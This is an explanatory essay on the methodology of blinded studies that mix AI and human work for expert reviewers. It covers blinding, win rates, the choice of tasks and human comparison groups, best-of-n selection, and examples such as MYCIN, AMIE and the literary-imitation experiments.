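# Blinded comparison of AI and human work by expert reviewers as evidence of AI capability

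## What a blinded insertion study is and what it could show

In a blinded insertion study, researchers place unlabeled work by an AI system among work by people and ask reviewers to judge all of it. The reviewers usually know the field. For example, lecturers grade exam answers, physicians rate treatment plans, and scientists score research proposals. Afterward, the researchers match each judgment to its source and compare the results for AI and human work. The design suits open-ended work, for which nobody can list the correct answers in advance, and commentators often cite the results as evidence of what AI can do.

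### The basic design

Suppose a history department wants to know how well an AI system writes essays. Twenty students each write an essay on a set question, and the researchers have the system write five more on the same question. An assistant removes the names, puts all 25 essays into one layout, shuffles and numbers them, and locks away the list that links numbers to authors. Three lecturers who have not seen the list grade every essay out of 100. After all the grades are in, the researchers open the list and compare the AI essays' grades with the students'.

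The 25 essays make up the *review pool*, the full set of human and AI items that the reviewers see. The 20 students are the *human comparison group*, the people whose work is compared with the AI's. The definition includes the time, tools and motives those people had, because these conditions change what a result means. If the students had one hour, no books and no credit to gain, a higher average for the AI essays shows only that the system beat students working under those conditions.

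*Blinding* means withholding from the judges any information about each item's source. Without it, a lecturer may base a grade on who wrote the essay rather than on its quality. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) measured this label effect by showing people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau beside versions generated by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels, or swapped labels. The 556 participants tended to prefer whichever text was labelled as human, and so did 13 AI models given the same task. The degree of blinding varies, since lecturers may or may not know that some of the essays come from an AI.

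Most measurements of AI use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. If a system solves 80 of 100 algebra problems, any competent marker will give it 80, and no human needs to take the test for comparison. This only works when someone already knows the answers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested research planning, which has no answer key. Reviewers scored unlabelled one-page plans for eight projects, with one plan by a human researcher and three by AI systems for each project. The human reviewers put the human plan ahead in five of the eight projects. But the result of such a comparison depends on how good the human work is. The AI plans did best relative to the human plan where that plan was weak, especially in a gravitational-wave project whose human plan scored 2.4 out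 of 5. If a stronger researcher had planned that project, the same AI plans would have looked worse.

In some studies, judges don't grade each item but compare two and pick the better one. The *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which judges prefer a given item, or the items from a given source. Pairing each of the five AI essays with each of the twenty student essays gives 100 comparisons, and if the lecturers prefer the AI essay in 60 of them, its win rate is 60%. *GDPval* (2025), a comparison of AI and human work on professional tasks, reports a rate of 47.6% for its best model, but this counts ties as wins, so a system that tied every time would score 100%.

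A win rate also measures AI work only relative to the human work it is compared with. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a preference alone doesn't provide a grade that holds when the cohort changes. An AI essay worth 45 marks beats every student essay worth 40, but it still fails if the pass mark is 50.

### Where the design comes from

Hiding the source is an old precaution in medicine. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) describes how a French royal commission under Benjamin Franklin tested Anton Mesmer's "animal magnetism" in 1784. Blindfolded people felt its effects when the investigators told them they were receiving it, whether or not they were. Blinding the patient is not always possible. In the streptomycin trial of the 1940s, the researchers thought it unethical to give sham injections. The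 James Lind Library uses this case to explain that researchers can instead keep the people who assess the outcomes unaware of who received what. This is the medical practice closest to having reviewers judge unlabelled essays. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) hid the source for another purpose. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, and then a machine takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators held five-minute conversations of this kind and took GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time.

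*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, on ten difficult cases of meningitis. An earlier unblinded study had been hard to interpret, partly because of possible bias. This time the researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, and the treatment the patient actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all of them in a standard format and random order, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. The raters judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the Stanford physicians and 30% for the student.

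### Three questions that reports often merge

Turing's game tests whether a judge can identify the source of the work. The MYCIN study tested whether judges thought the work was good. A study can also test whether the work would earn a pass, an acceptance or a prize, whichever matters in practice. Work can succeed on one of these tests and fail on another, as three invented outcomes of the essay study show. In all three, the students average 62, the best student essay gets 84, the pass mark is 50 and the department gives a prize to the top essay.

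| Outcome | AI essays identified | AI grades | AI average | AI essays that pass | AI takes the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 70, 70, 71, 72, 72 | 71 | 5 | No |
| B | 1 of 5 | 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 | 52 | 5 | No |
| C | 1 of 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 90 | 50 | 1 | Yes |

In outcome A the lecturers recognise the AI every time and still prefer its essays to the average student's. Suppose that in B and C they also suspect four of the twenty students, which means they suspect one essay in five from either source. Their guesses then give no information about which essays the AI wrote. The undetected essays in B are mediocre, which readers would not learn from a headline such as "lecturers cannot tell AI essays from students'". In C the AI wins the prize even though its average is twelve marks below the students', because the prize goes to the single best entry.

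Something close to outcome A has happened with AI judges. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified the source of all 32 plans and scored the AI plans about one point higher on a five-point scale. The gap remained in a run where the AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing who wrote them. The four human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, well above chance, but gave the two groups nearly the same average scores, 3.51 and 3.52.

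Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can tell AI content from human content and found accuracy mostly near chance. In several of the studies that used application statements or manuscripts, evaluators also thought the AI documents were better. But a judge can recognise a machine because it is better at something. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong by 100.

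Practical decisions usually depend on more than quality. A competition that bars AI would reject all five essays in outcome A, whatever their grades. A grant panel considers the originality of the idea, which Liu and colleagues deliberately held fixed by giving every writer the same human-conceived project. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of which plans a funder would have funded.

### Three settings

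The most direct way to learn how reviewers would treat AI work in a real decision is to enter it covertly into a live process. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) did this with undergraduate psychology exams. The markers then behave as they do when a grade counts. Apart from the ethics of deceiving people at work, the drawback is that researchers cannot ask markers to guess the source of the work during marking without alerting them.

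In a comparison built for research, the reviewers agree to take part. The researchers can control the pool of work, have several people judge each item and collect guesses about its source. The comparison is somewhat less realistic because nobody's degree or funding depends on the scores, and reviewers who know that the pool includes AI work may read with that in mind. The MYCIN study avoided the second problem by not telling its evaluators that a computer was involved.

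Outside controlled research, accusations of AI writing troubled several literary awards in 2026. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts the dispute over a prizewinning entry in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine Granta put the story through the chatbot Claude, which responded that it was almost certainly not the unaided work of a human. The author insists that he wrote it, and Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that "perhaps we never will know". NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes another case, in which the accused winner of the Caine Prize was cleared.

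Such episodes resemble blinded insertion, since judges chose a text without knowing how its author produced it, but there is no record of which entries were AI-written. Even if an author confessed to using AI, the result would be hard to use, because nobody knows how many other AI entries the judges rejected or how much of the winning text the author wrote. The accused entries are also not a fair sample of all entries. According to NPR, all the accused authors were nonwhite, which has raised questions of bias.

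### The ladder of claims

A blinded study produces a set of verdicts, and people draw conclusions of very different strength from them. From weakest to strongest:

1. These judges preferred these items.
2. Experts in this field prefer such items.
3. The AI does this task as well as experts.
4. The AI can do the job.
5. AI is improving at a given rate.

A claim about only the judges and items in the study requires only a sound procedure, in which the blinding works, the order is random, and the researchers report how they chose the items. A claim about experts in general also requires judges who resemble the field's experts, and enough tasks and AI outputs to represent those not tested. Three lecturers from one department reading five AI essays on one question could not support the general claim.

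The choice of judges can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human prose with prose from AI models given only a prompt. The trained readers strongly preferred the writing quality of the human excerpts, while the general readers favoured that of the AI excerpts.

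To claim that the AI does the task as well as experts, a study must also show that the human comparison group worked as experts normally do and that the judges' preferences track real quality. Yu and colleagues partly met both requirements. They let their prescribers consult any textbook and set no time limit. They also ran a simple outcome check, meaning a later test of whether the preferred work was better, by comparing each prescription with the organism that had caused the illness. MYCIN covered every treatable organism. So did a faculty physician whose prescriptions the evaluators found acceptable only 42.5% of the time, while a colleague whose prescriptions they found acceptable 62.5% of the time missed one. Approval and effectiveness did not fully match even among specialists, although ten cases are too few to make much of a single miss, and the check ignored the harm of prescribing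 too many drugs.

A job includes more than the task tested in the study. MYCIN worked from a written summary that someone else had compiled from the patient's history, examination and laboratory results. Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patient care. Showing that an AI can do the job requires evidence about the job's other tasks, how they fit together, and what happens after a mistake.

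Public accounts often skip these steps. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had contracts professors choose between unlabelled answers to students' questions. They caution that they measured the quality of answers, not learning or richer tutoring. Stanford Law School's headline, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, presents the professors' preference as superior performance. The ABA Journal went further and made it a claim about the job of tutoring, under the headline *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

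Estimating a rate of improvement requires at least two measurements that differ only in the AI system. The tasks, the human work, the standard of judging and the elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and selection that researchers use to get the AI's entry) all have to stay the same. *GDPval* tested successive OpenAI models on one set of tasks and found that performance rose roughly linearly. Most studies measure performance at only one date. Liu and colleagues tested AI planners from mid-2025, which were out of date by the time the paper was ready because coordinating so many researchers is slow.

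A rate of change also describes only what each measurement can show. If win rates in three comparable studies go from 20% to 40% to 60%, the judges' preference for the AI's work has risen by 20 points each time. We would need other evidence about the job to tell whether the AI came closer to doing it, and how quickly.

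## Choosing the tasks and the human work to compare against

Researchers have to decide what work to ask for, such as an essay or a treatment plan, and whose work to compare with the AI's. These decisions can determine much of the result before anyone grades the work. In medicine, for example, researchers have compared AI with physicians working under very different conditions, from unpaid replies on a public forum to ordinary clinic visits.

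### Why short written answers dominate

A 200-word medical answer suits blinded comparison well. Three physicians can read it in a few minutes, the question contains everything they need, and the AI's version costs almost nothing to produce. A month of work on a hospital ward is harder to judge, because the reviewers would have to read the whole record and get to know the patients. Researchers therefore tend to leave such work out, whether or not an AI could do it.

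The omission still helps the AI. When a question states all the relevant facts, judges can reward little beyond a clear and thorough reply. A physician gets no credit for having known the patient for ten years, being able to phone the laboratory, or noticing if the patient looks worse next week.

Even studies that start from real clinical work tend to narrow it. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) used ten real exchanges from a health record system but excluded administrative ones. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer task, writing a full case report on a patient with a rare disease. An AI model produced the starting notes from published reports by removing the background literature and the final diagnostic argument and keeping the facts about the patient. The physicians who wrote those reports had already selected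 these facts from a larger record, so the system didn't have to do that part of the job.

Blinded studies that involve contact with patients have mostly used actors. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Google's experimental consultation system, AMIE, in video calls with actors playing patients. Actors can imitate a wince or a limp but not a rash, so the study left out skin conditions. It also left out children, pregnancy, intimate examinations, hospital inpatients and the routine follow-up of chronic illness, a staple of primary care.

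### From a population of tasks to a sample

A result about a kind of work requires a definition of that work. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a year. Of these, 1,000 are general medical questions that a stranger could answer from the message alone. The other 9,000 concern appointments, prescriptions, test results or something in the patient's record. Judges prefer the AI's reply to the clinic's own for 80% of the general questions and 30% of the rest. To get the overall win rate, multiply each type's win rate by its share of the messages and add:

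0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

A study that tested only general questions would report 80%, and anyone who applied that result to patient messages would be wrong about which side did better.

The remedy is to write down the population first (for example, all messages to this clinic in 2026), get a complete list, and draw from it at random before producing any AI answers. If some types are rare, researchers can draw a fixed number from each type and weight the results afterward, as in the sum above. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* drew 20 random questions from each of five specialties on a German website where specialists answer patients. A plain average over those 100 questions treats the five specialties as equally common, which suits comparing specialties but not describing the website's traffic. The study also had to exclude questions that the specialists had not answered, because there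 was no human answer to compare, and those questions may well differ from the others.

Many studies use handpicked tasks instead. In the contracts-law study, Salinas and colleagues had each of 16 professors submit eight questions and then chose 40 that they considered representative. How well their results extend to what students really ask depends on how representative those 40 questions are. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a 2026 study of questions about weight-loss surgery, the researchers deliberately selected questions that chatbots could be expected to answer correctly. The chatbots scored higher than the experts for accuracy and completeness.

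A few clear successes on handpicked tasks can refute a claim that AI can't do something, but they can't show how often AI succeeds across the field. Readers can still learn something from handpicked tasks if they know which side the selection favored. The chatbots' lead on the surgery questions is probably larger than it would be on a random sample of patients' questions, whereas a lead on questions chosen because AI models had failed them would be more impressive than its size suggests.

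### Volunteer physicians on a forum

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, sampled their tasks carefully, but their human comparison group was much weaker. They used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators verify the credentials of health professionals. The researchers could not use messages from a real clinic because ChatGPT did not comply with US privacy law for health data.

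Ayers et al. (2023) randomly drew 195 patient questions that were posted in October 2022 and answered by a physician. That December, they put each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians compared each pair of replies, unlabelled and in random order, picking the better one and rating both for quality and empathy. The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6%.

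The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One person who had splashed bleach in an eye asked about going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot explained how to flush the eye, for how long, and which symptoms called for urgent care. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply. A brief reply could still win when it contained a specific clinical idea. For a cough lasting several weeks, a physician suggested a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma, and two of the three evaluators preferred this to the chatbot's longer general advice.

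The chatbot's win rate fell to 71.4% against physician replies longer than the median, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter, which starts at only about 62 words. The decline may mean that physicians who made more effort gave better answers, or that evaluators preferred longer answers regardless of quality. These data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The forum replies are a fair sample of what a person who posted there in October 2022 and got an answer would have received from a physician for free. That person probably would have found the chatbot's reply better. But the forum replies don't represent what physicians write to their own patients, still less the best that physicians can do. The volunteers had no medical record to consult, no continuing responsibility for the patient and no pay. They also didn't know that anyone would later grade their replies against a chatbot's,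 so they had little reason to add to a short reply that answered the question. Ayers and colleagues point out that physicians may also draw on an established relationship with a patient, and that many messages to clinics concern appointments, refills or personal test results, which the study didn't cover. The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and they did not separately check the replies for accuracy.

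Later studies have reused this comparison group. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, published in 2025, replicated the result with a large sample of online participants. The researchers also coded the wording of the replies and found that the chatbot's appeared less hurried and contained more validation and more praise for seeking help. In 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies tagged as coming from Reddit physicians with replies from newer models. In nine of ten areas of quality, at least 45% of the ratings of the physicians' replies were negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings in nine of the ten areas. With more judges and newer models, these studies strengthen the evidence that people prefer chatbot answers to forum replies, but they do not show how chatbots compare with physicians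 working under other conditions.

Physicians did better when they gave advice as part of their work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of real-world counselling on drug treatment, they outperformed ChatGPT even though its answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. However, the evaluators recognised almost every chatbot answer, and bias from knowing the source may explain part of the physicians' lead.

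### Physicians closer to their normal work

Google's AMIE studies have gradually given their physicians more realistic conditions. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), 20 primary care physicians from India and Canada consulted with patient actors by text chat, which suits a language model but is not how most physicians normally work.

Nagda and colleagues measured how much the medium matters in a pilot with 20 acted cases. For each case, both AMIE and physicians held one consultation by text, one by audio and one by video. A Gemini model then scored each consultation on a checklist for that case, giving these averages as a percentage of the available points:

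| Medium | AMIE | Physicians | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 72.4 | 55.6 | 16.8 |
| Audio | 73.7 | 66.7 | 7.0 |
| Video | 79.7 | 68.9 | 10.8 |

Being able to talk raised the physicians' average by 11 points. In the first row, AMIE leads by 16.8 points. If we change only the physicians' medium, comparing AMIE on text with physicians on video, the lead falls to 3.5 points, well within the margin of error for 20 cases. AMIE runs on Gemini models, and an AI judge may favour models from its own family. That would distort the comparison between AMIE and the physicians more than the comparison between physicians who typed and those who spoke.

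Holding the AI and the humans to the same rules can also put the humans at a disadvantage. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that interviewed patients but left medical advice to a supervising physician. It was compared with two human groups working under the same restrictions. One was made up of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers had built the AI to work this way, but the clinicians had to adapt to it.

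In the main video study, Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE with ten board-certified primary care physicians on 100 new cases. The physicians averaged 4.5 years' experience since residency. Twenty other primary care physicians, who averaged about 15 years' experience, scored recordings of the consultations without being told which were AMIE's. AMIE earned 83% of the points on the case checklists, and the physicians earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, and the physicians' in 77%. With three guesses allowed, the figures were 98% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

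The largest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. The physicians often asked about symptoms instead of guiding the patient through an examination on camera. Nagda and colleagues suggest that this may reflect habits from in-person practice, and they caution that the value of these extra examinations to patients still needs study. The physicians also had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face, which may have reduced their rapport with patients. AMIE's voice sounded synthetic, so the evaluators could often have guessed which consultations were AMIE's.

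In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) compared AMIE with clinicians on real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment and then saw a clinician as usual. Blinded physicians compared the diagnoses and treatment plans for 98 patients. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

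This human comparison group had advantages that earlier ones lacked. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. They also received AMIE's transcript before the visit, so the human entries were partly AI-assisted, although in 16 of 60 completed surveys clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read it. On the other hand, the researchers took the clinicians' plans from patient charts, which clinicians write to document care rather than to win a comparison. With only 98 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference in quality.

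The patients also differed from the clinic's usual patients. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. About half the participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

AMIE had a clear lead over physicians on video calls with actors but no overall lead over clinicians in a real clinic. We can't tell whether the lead disappeared because the clinicians could work normally, since the two studies also used different AI models, patients and scoring.

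AI can outscore human experts even when the experts have extra time and tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access on a set of clinical tasks that OpenAI released in 2026. Tokenfeed gives the scores as 59.0 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for the physicians. OpenAI matched the physicians to the specialty of each task and added extra examples that were difficult for its own recent models, so the selection worked against the AI. However, the answers were scored with physician-written checklists, rather than by judges comparing unlabelled answers.

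### The average human or the best one

"AI outperforms doctors" usually means that the AI's average was higher than the doctors' average, so some doctors may still have done better than the AI. In the contracts-law study, where the professors had about three minutes per answer, Salinas and colleagues found that the professors' answers won 24.67% of their comparisons with the AI answers. Individual professors' win rates ranged from 2.96% to 51.15%, so the AI was far ahead of the average professor and roughly level with the best.

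The group was also not a random sample of law professors. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from the same casebook, and 16 took part. Professors at the 14 top-ranked law schools made up 38% of the participants but 22% of those invited.

Sometimes the comparison group is too small to represent the average physician. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians (fully trained doctors) on randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, and two other attending physicians judged the lists blind. The published version of 2026 covers 76 patients. At the first assessment on arrival, according to the medical reference service epocrates,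 the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), and the physicians did so in 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38).

The model's lead shrank as more information became available. In the earlier version, with 79 patients, the model scored 63 at hospital admission and the two physicians scored 60 and 54. A different pair of physicians could easily have changed the order. Fortune (2026) reports that both specialised in internal medicine, so the study doesn't show how the model compares with emergency physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about where to send patients and what to do immediately, rather than what disease they have.

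The human average is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a typical answer. A claim that AI has passed human ability requires a comparison with the best people, but the top score on a short test tends to overstate that person's ability. Suppose ten physicians are equally good and would each average 70 points over a very long test. On a short test, luck moves each physician's score up or down, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 76 on average, or 1.5 standard deviations above 70. An AI that scored 73 would appear worse than the best physician even though it was better than all ten. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the best physician and the other half to compare that physician with the AI.

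### One AI score against three human groups

In a hypothetical study, an AI answers 50 patient questions. Blinded judges grade every answer against a fixed standard, and the AI averages 70 out of 100. The researchers also recruit 30 equally qualified physicians and randomly assign them to three groups of ten, which get three minutes, 30 minutes and a full day per question, respectively. The test is long enough that luck hardly affects the scores.

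| Time per answer | AI | Average physician | Best physician | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 70 | 55 | 72 | AI outperforms doctors |
| 30 minutes | 70 | 70 | 82 | AI matches doctors |
| 1 day | 70 | 84 | 93 | Doctors outperform AI |

The AI's answers are the same in every row, and only the time given to the physicians changes. That change moves the AI from 15 points ahead of the average physician to 14 points behind. A writer who compared the AI with the best physician instead could report that doctors beat AI in all three rows.

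How much time the physicians in the comparison should have depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. If patients now get a reply that a physician wrote in three minutes between appointments, the relevant comparison is with physicians who had three minutes. For a hospital that pays specialists to spend a day on a written second opinion, it is with specialists who had a day. The most informative summary would be that the AI's answers were as good as those an average physician writes in a given time, such as half an hour. Few readers could work this out from a study that used only one time limit.

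Real scores may rise much less with time than these do. A physician who doesn't know the answer after 30 minutes may not know it after a day, and on some tasks the AI would stay ahead in every row. Finding out requires testing the same questions with more than one time limit.

### What to look for

Before relying on a result, a reader should look for these facts:

- where the tasks came from, and whether the researchers drew them at random or picked them
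- which tasks the researchers left out, and how much of the real work those make up
- whether someone had already gathered and sorted the facts that the AI received
- how many people produced the human work, how experienced they were in this exact kind of task, and how many others declined to take part
- how long they had, what they could look up, and whether they could use AI
- whether they had pay or another reason to do well, and knew that someone would judge the work
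- whether they worked in their usual way or in a format that suited the AI
- whether the headline compares the AI with the average person or the best one

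## Producing and selecting the AI entries

Suppose the history department has its question and twenty student essays, and now needs five essays from an AI system. An assistant could type the question into a chatbot five times and use the replies, or spend a week refining the instructions, give the system access to a library, generate fifty essays and ask a historian to pick the best five. Either set would count as "the AI essays", but the second would probably earn better grades. Any result therefore describes an AI system used in a particular way, and readers need to know how the essays were produced and selected.

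### From model to finished entry

A study should name the exact model and version it tested, since a product such as ChatGPT keeps its name while the model behind it changes. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, ran The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, on a range of models. An automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from more recently released models. An older model's loss to human work is therefore weak evidence about its successors, though a win is more likely to hold for them.

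A careless prompt can hide a model's ability. Students may have heard all term that their department rewards essays that take sides in historians' disputes, but a model asked only for "an essay on the causes of the First World War" doesn't have that information. A very detailed prompt can contribute part of the answer. If a historian lists the four arguments that the essay should make, the lecturers will partly be grading the historian. Researchers should also develop the prompt on questions that are not in the study, so that the AI doesn't get practice attempts at the exam questions.

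When a model can search the web or run code, the comparison tests the model and its tools together. This is often more useful than testing the model alone, because people use models with such tools, but the results are easier to interpret if the human comparison group had similar help.

Even slight human editing of an AI entry can decide the outcome. Correcting one wrong date might raise an essay from a fail to a pass, and the editor has then contributed knowledge that the AI lacked. Once someone changes the content, the study measures a person and an AI working together. A newspaper or a law firm may want to know how well the two perform together, but a fair comparison would then give the human writers an editor too.

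The simplest entry is a single attempt that nobody edits. It gives a low estimate of what the AI could do, since better instructions or more attempts might have improved the result. It also fairly represents what people get if they ask once and use the answer.

### Picking the best of several attempts

AI systems usually produce a different text each time they run. Suppose that the AI's essays average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 5, and that the students average 62. If the assistant submits the first essay that comes out, the AI will be two marks behind on average. Now suppose that a historian has the system write ten essays for each entry and submits the best. If quality is normally distributed, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

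60 + 1.54 × 5 = 67.7

The AI now leads the average student by almost six marks, with the same model and the same prompt.

Selecting the best of several AI entries can greatly raise the AI win rate. If AI and human essays were equally good and equally variable, a single AI essay would win half its comparisons, but the best of ten would win 91%. This is because the human essay is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all eleven, and it beats the best AI essay only when it ranks first, which happens one time in eleven.

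Both figures assume that the historian ranks the essays exactly as the lecturers would. With a less reliable picker, the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the picker's ratings and the lecturers' grades. At a correlation of 0.5, the chosen essay would average about 64, and at zero it would average 60. Much of the gain thus comes from the picker's skill, so a best-of-ten result with a historian choosing measures the historian and the AI together. If the AI system ranks its own drafts without help, the gain can be credited to the system, although it costs ten times as much to run.

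This is why researchers must report the attempts they discarded. The table shows the average quality of the system's attempts implied by a selected entry worth 68 marks, again assuming a standard deviation of 5 and a perfect picker.

| Attempts per entry | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Implied average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 65 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60 |
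| 100 | 2.51 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 52 |

The lecturers see the same essay in every row. Someone who uses the system without a historian's help will get the quality shown in the last column.

Selective reporting is a worse problem when the outcome is a simple acceptance or rejection. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers to blind review, announce the acceptances and never mention the failures. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, twenty submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one.

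Selection isn't unfair in itself, because people discard drafts too. A student might write two introductions and keep the better one. But the student makes that choice, and few students write ten complete essays for one assignment.

### Matching length and format

Length may explain part of the chatbot's lead in the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the same word limit for AI and human entries. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that their system received the page limit of its target venue and the current length of its draft, and adjusted the text without a human editor.

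Giving AI and human entries the same length limit changes the claim to one about quality at equal length. That claim suits an exam or a journal, which sets a limit anyway. It may not suit patient messages, because a patient who uses a chatbot gets the long answer and may be better off with it. A limit can also hurt the side that would normally write more or less. A physician who would otherwise write 50 words may pad an answer to reach 200, and a chatbot that has to stop at 50 may drop a warning.

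Format raises the same difficulty. Headings and bullet points can make a text look more careful than it is, so researchers often put all the entries into one plain layout, as in the MYCIN study. But a numbered list does help someone trying to flush bleach out of an eye. Some researchers also rewrite the human entries in a neutral style, so the judges no longer see what the person wrote. When resources allow, the most informative approach is to have judges compare the AI and human entries in both their natural and matched versions. At a minimum, a study should report the average length of the AI entries and of the human entries.

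### What fine-tuning did to literary prose

In experiments on literary imitation, changing how the AI text was elicited reversed the experts' verdict. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words. The writers could choose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per excerpt.

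For each author, the writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style prepared with doctoral students of English, and a summary of what the new excerpt should contain. In the first condition, three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material and each wrote one excerpt per author. The researchers paired these 150 AI excerpts with the 150 human ones.

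The second condition added fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model for a particular purpose. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. They excluded from the training data the original passage that the writers and the AI had to recreate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, giving 90 pairs.

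The same 28 writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 lay judges recruited online. Three experts and five lay judges saw each pair without labels and had to choose one text, and the majority in each group decided the pair. For faithfulness to the author's style, they also saw the original passage. The AI's win rates were:

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | Shift in points |
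|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% | +44.9 |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% | +12.9 |
| Experts, faithfulness to style | 28.0% | 81.1% | +53.1 |
| Lay judges, faithfulness to style | 47.3% | 80.0% | +32.7 |

When the AI was only prompted, experts chose the human text for quality in 82.7% of pairs, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI text. Lay judges already leaned toward the prompted AI's text on quality, so fine-tuning had less room to change their preference.

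The two conditions differ in more than the fine-tuning, since the second used only one of the three models and 30 of the 50 authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a later analysis of the same experiments with more general readers, partly deals with this by comparing the conditions author by author. With experts and general readers pooled, the AI's win rate for quality rose for 24 of the 30 authors, and the median change was 13.4 points. General readers make up most of that pool, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the shift among experts. When the later analysis counted individual judgments rather than majority votes, experts modestly preferred the fine-tuned AI, with an estimated win rate for quality of 58%, compared with 70% among general readers.

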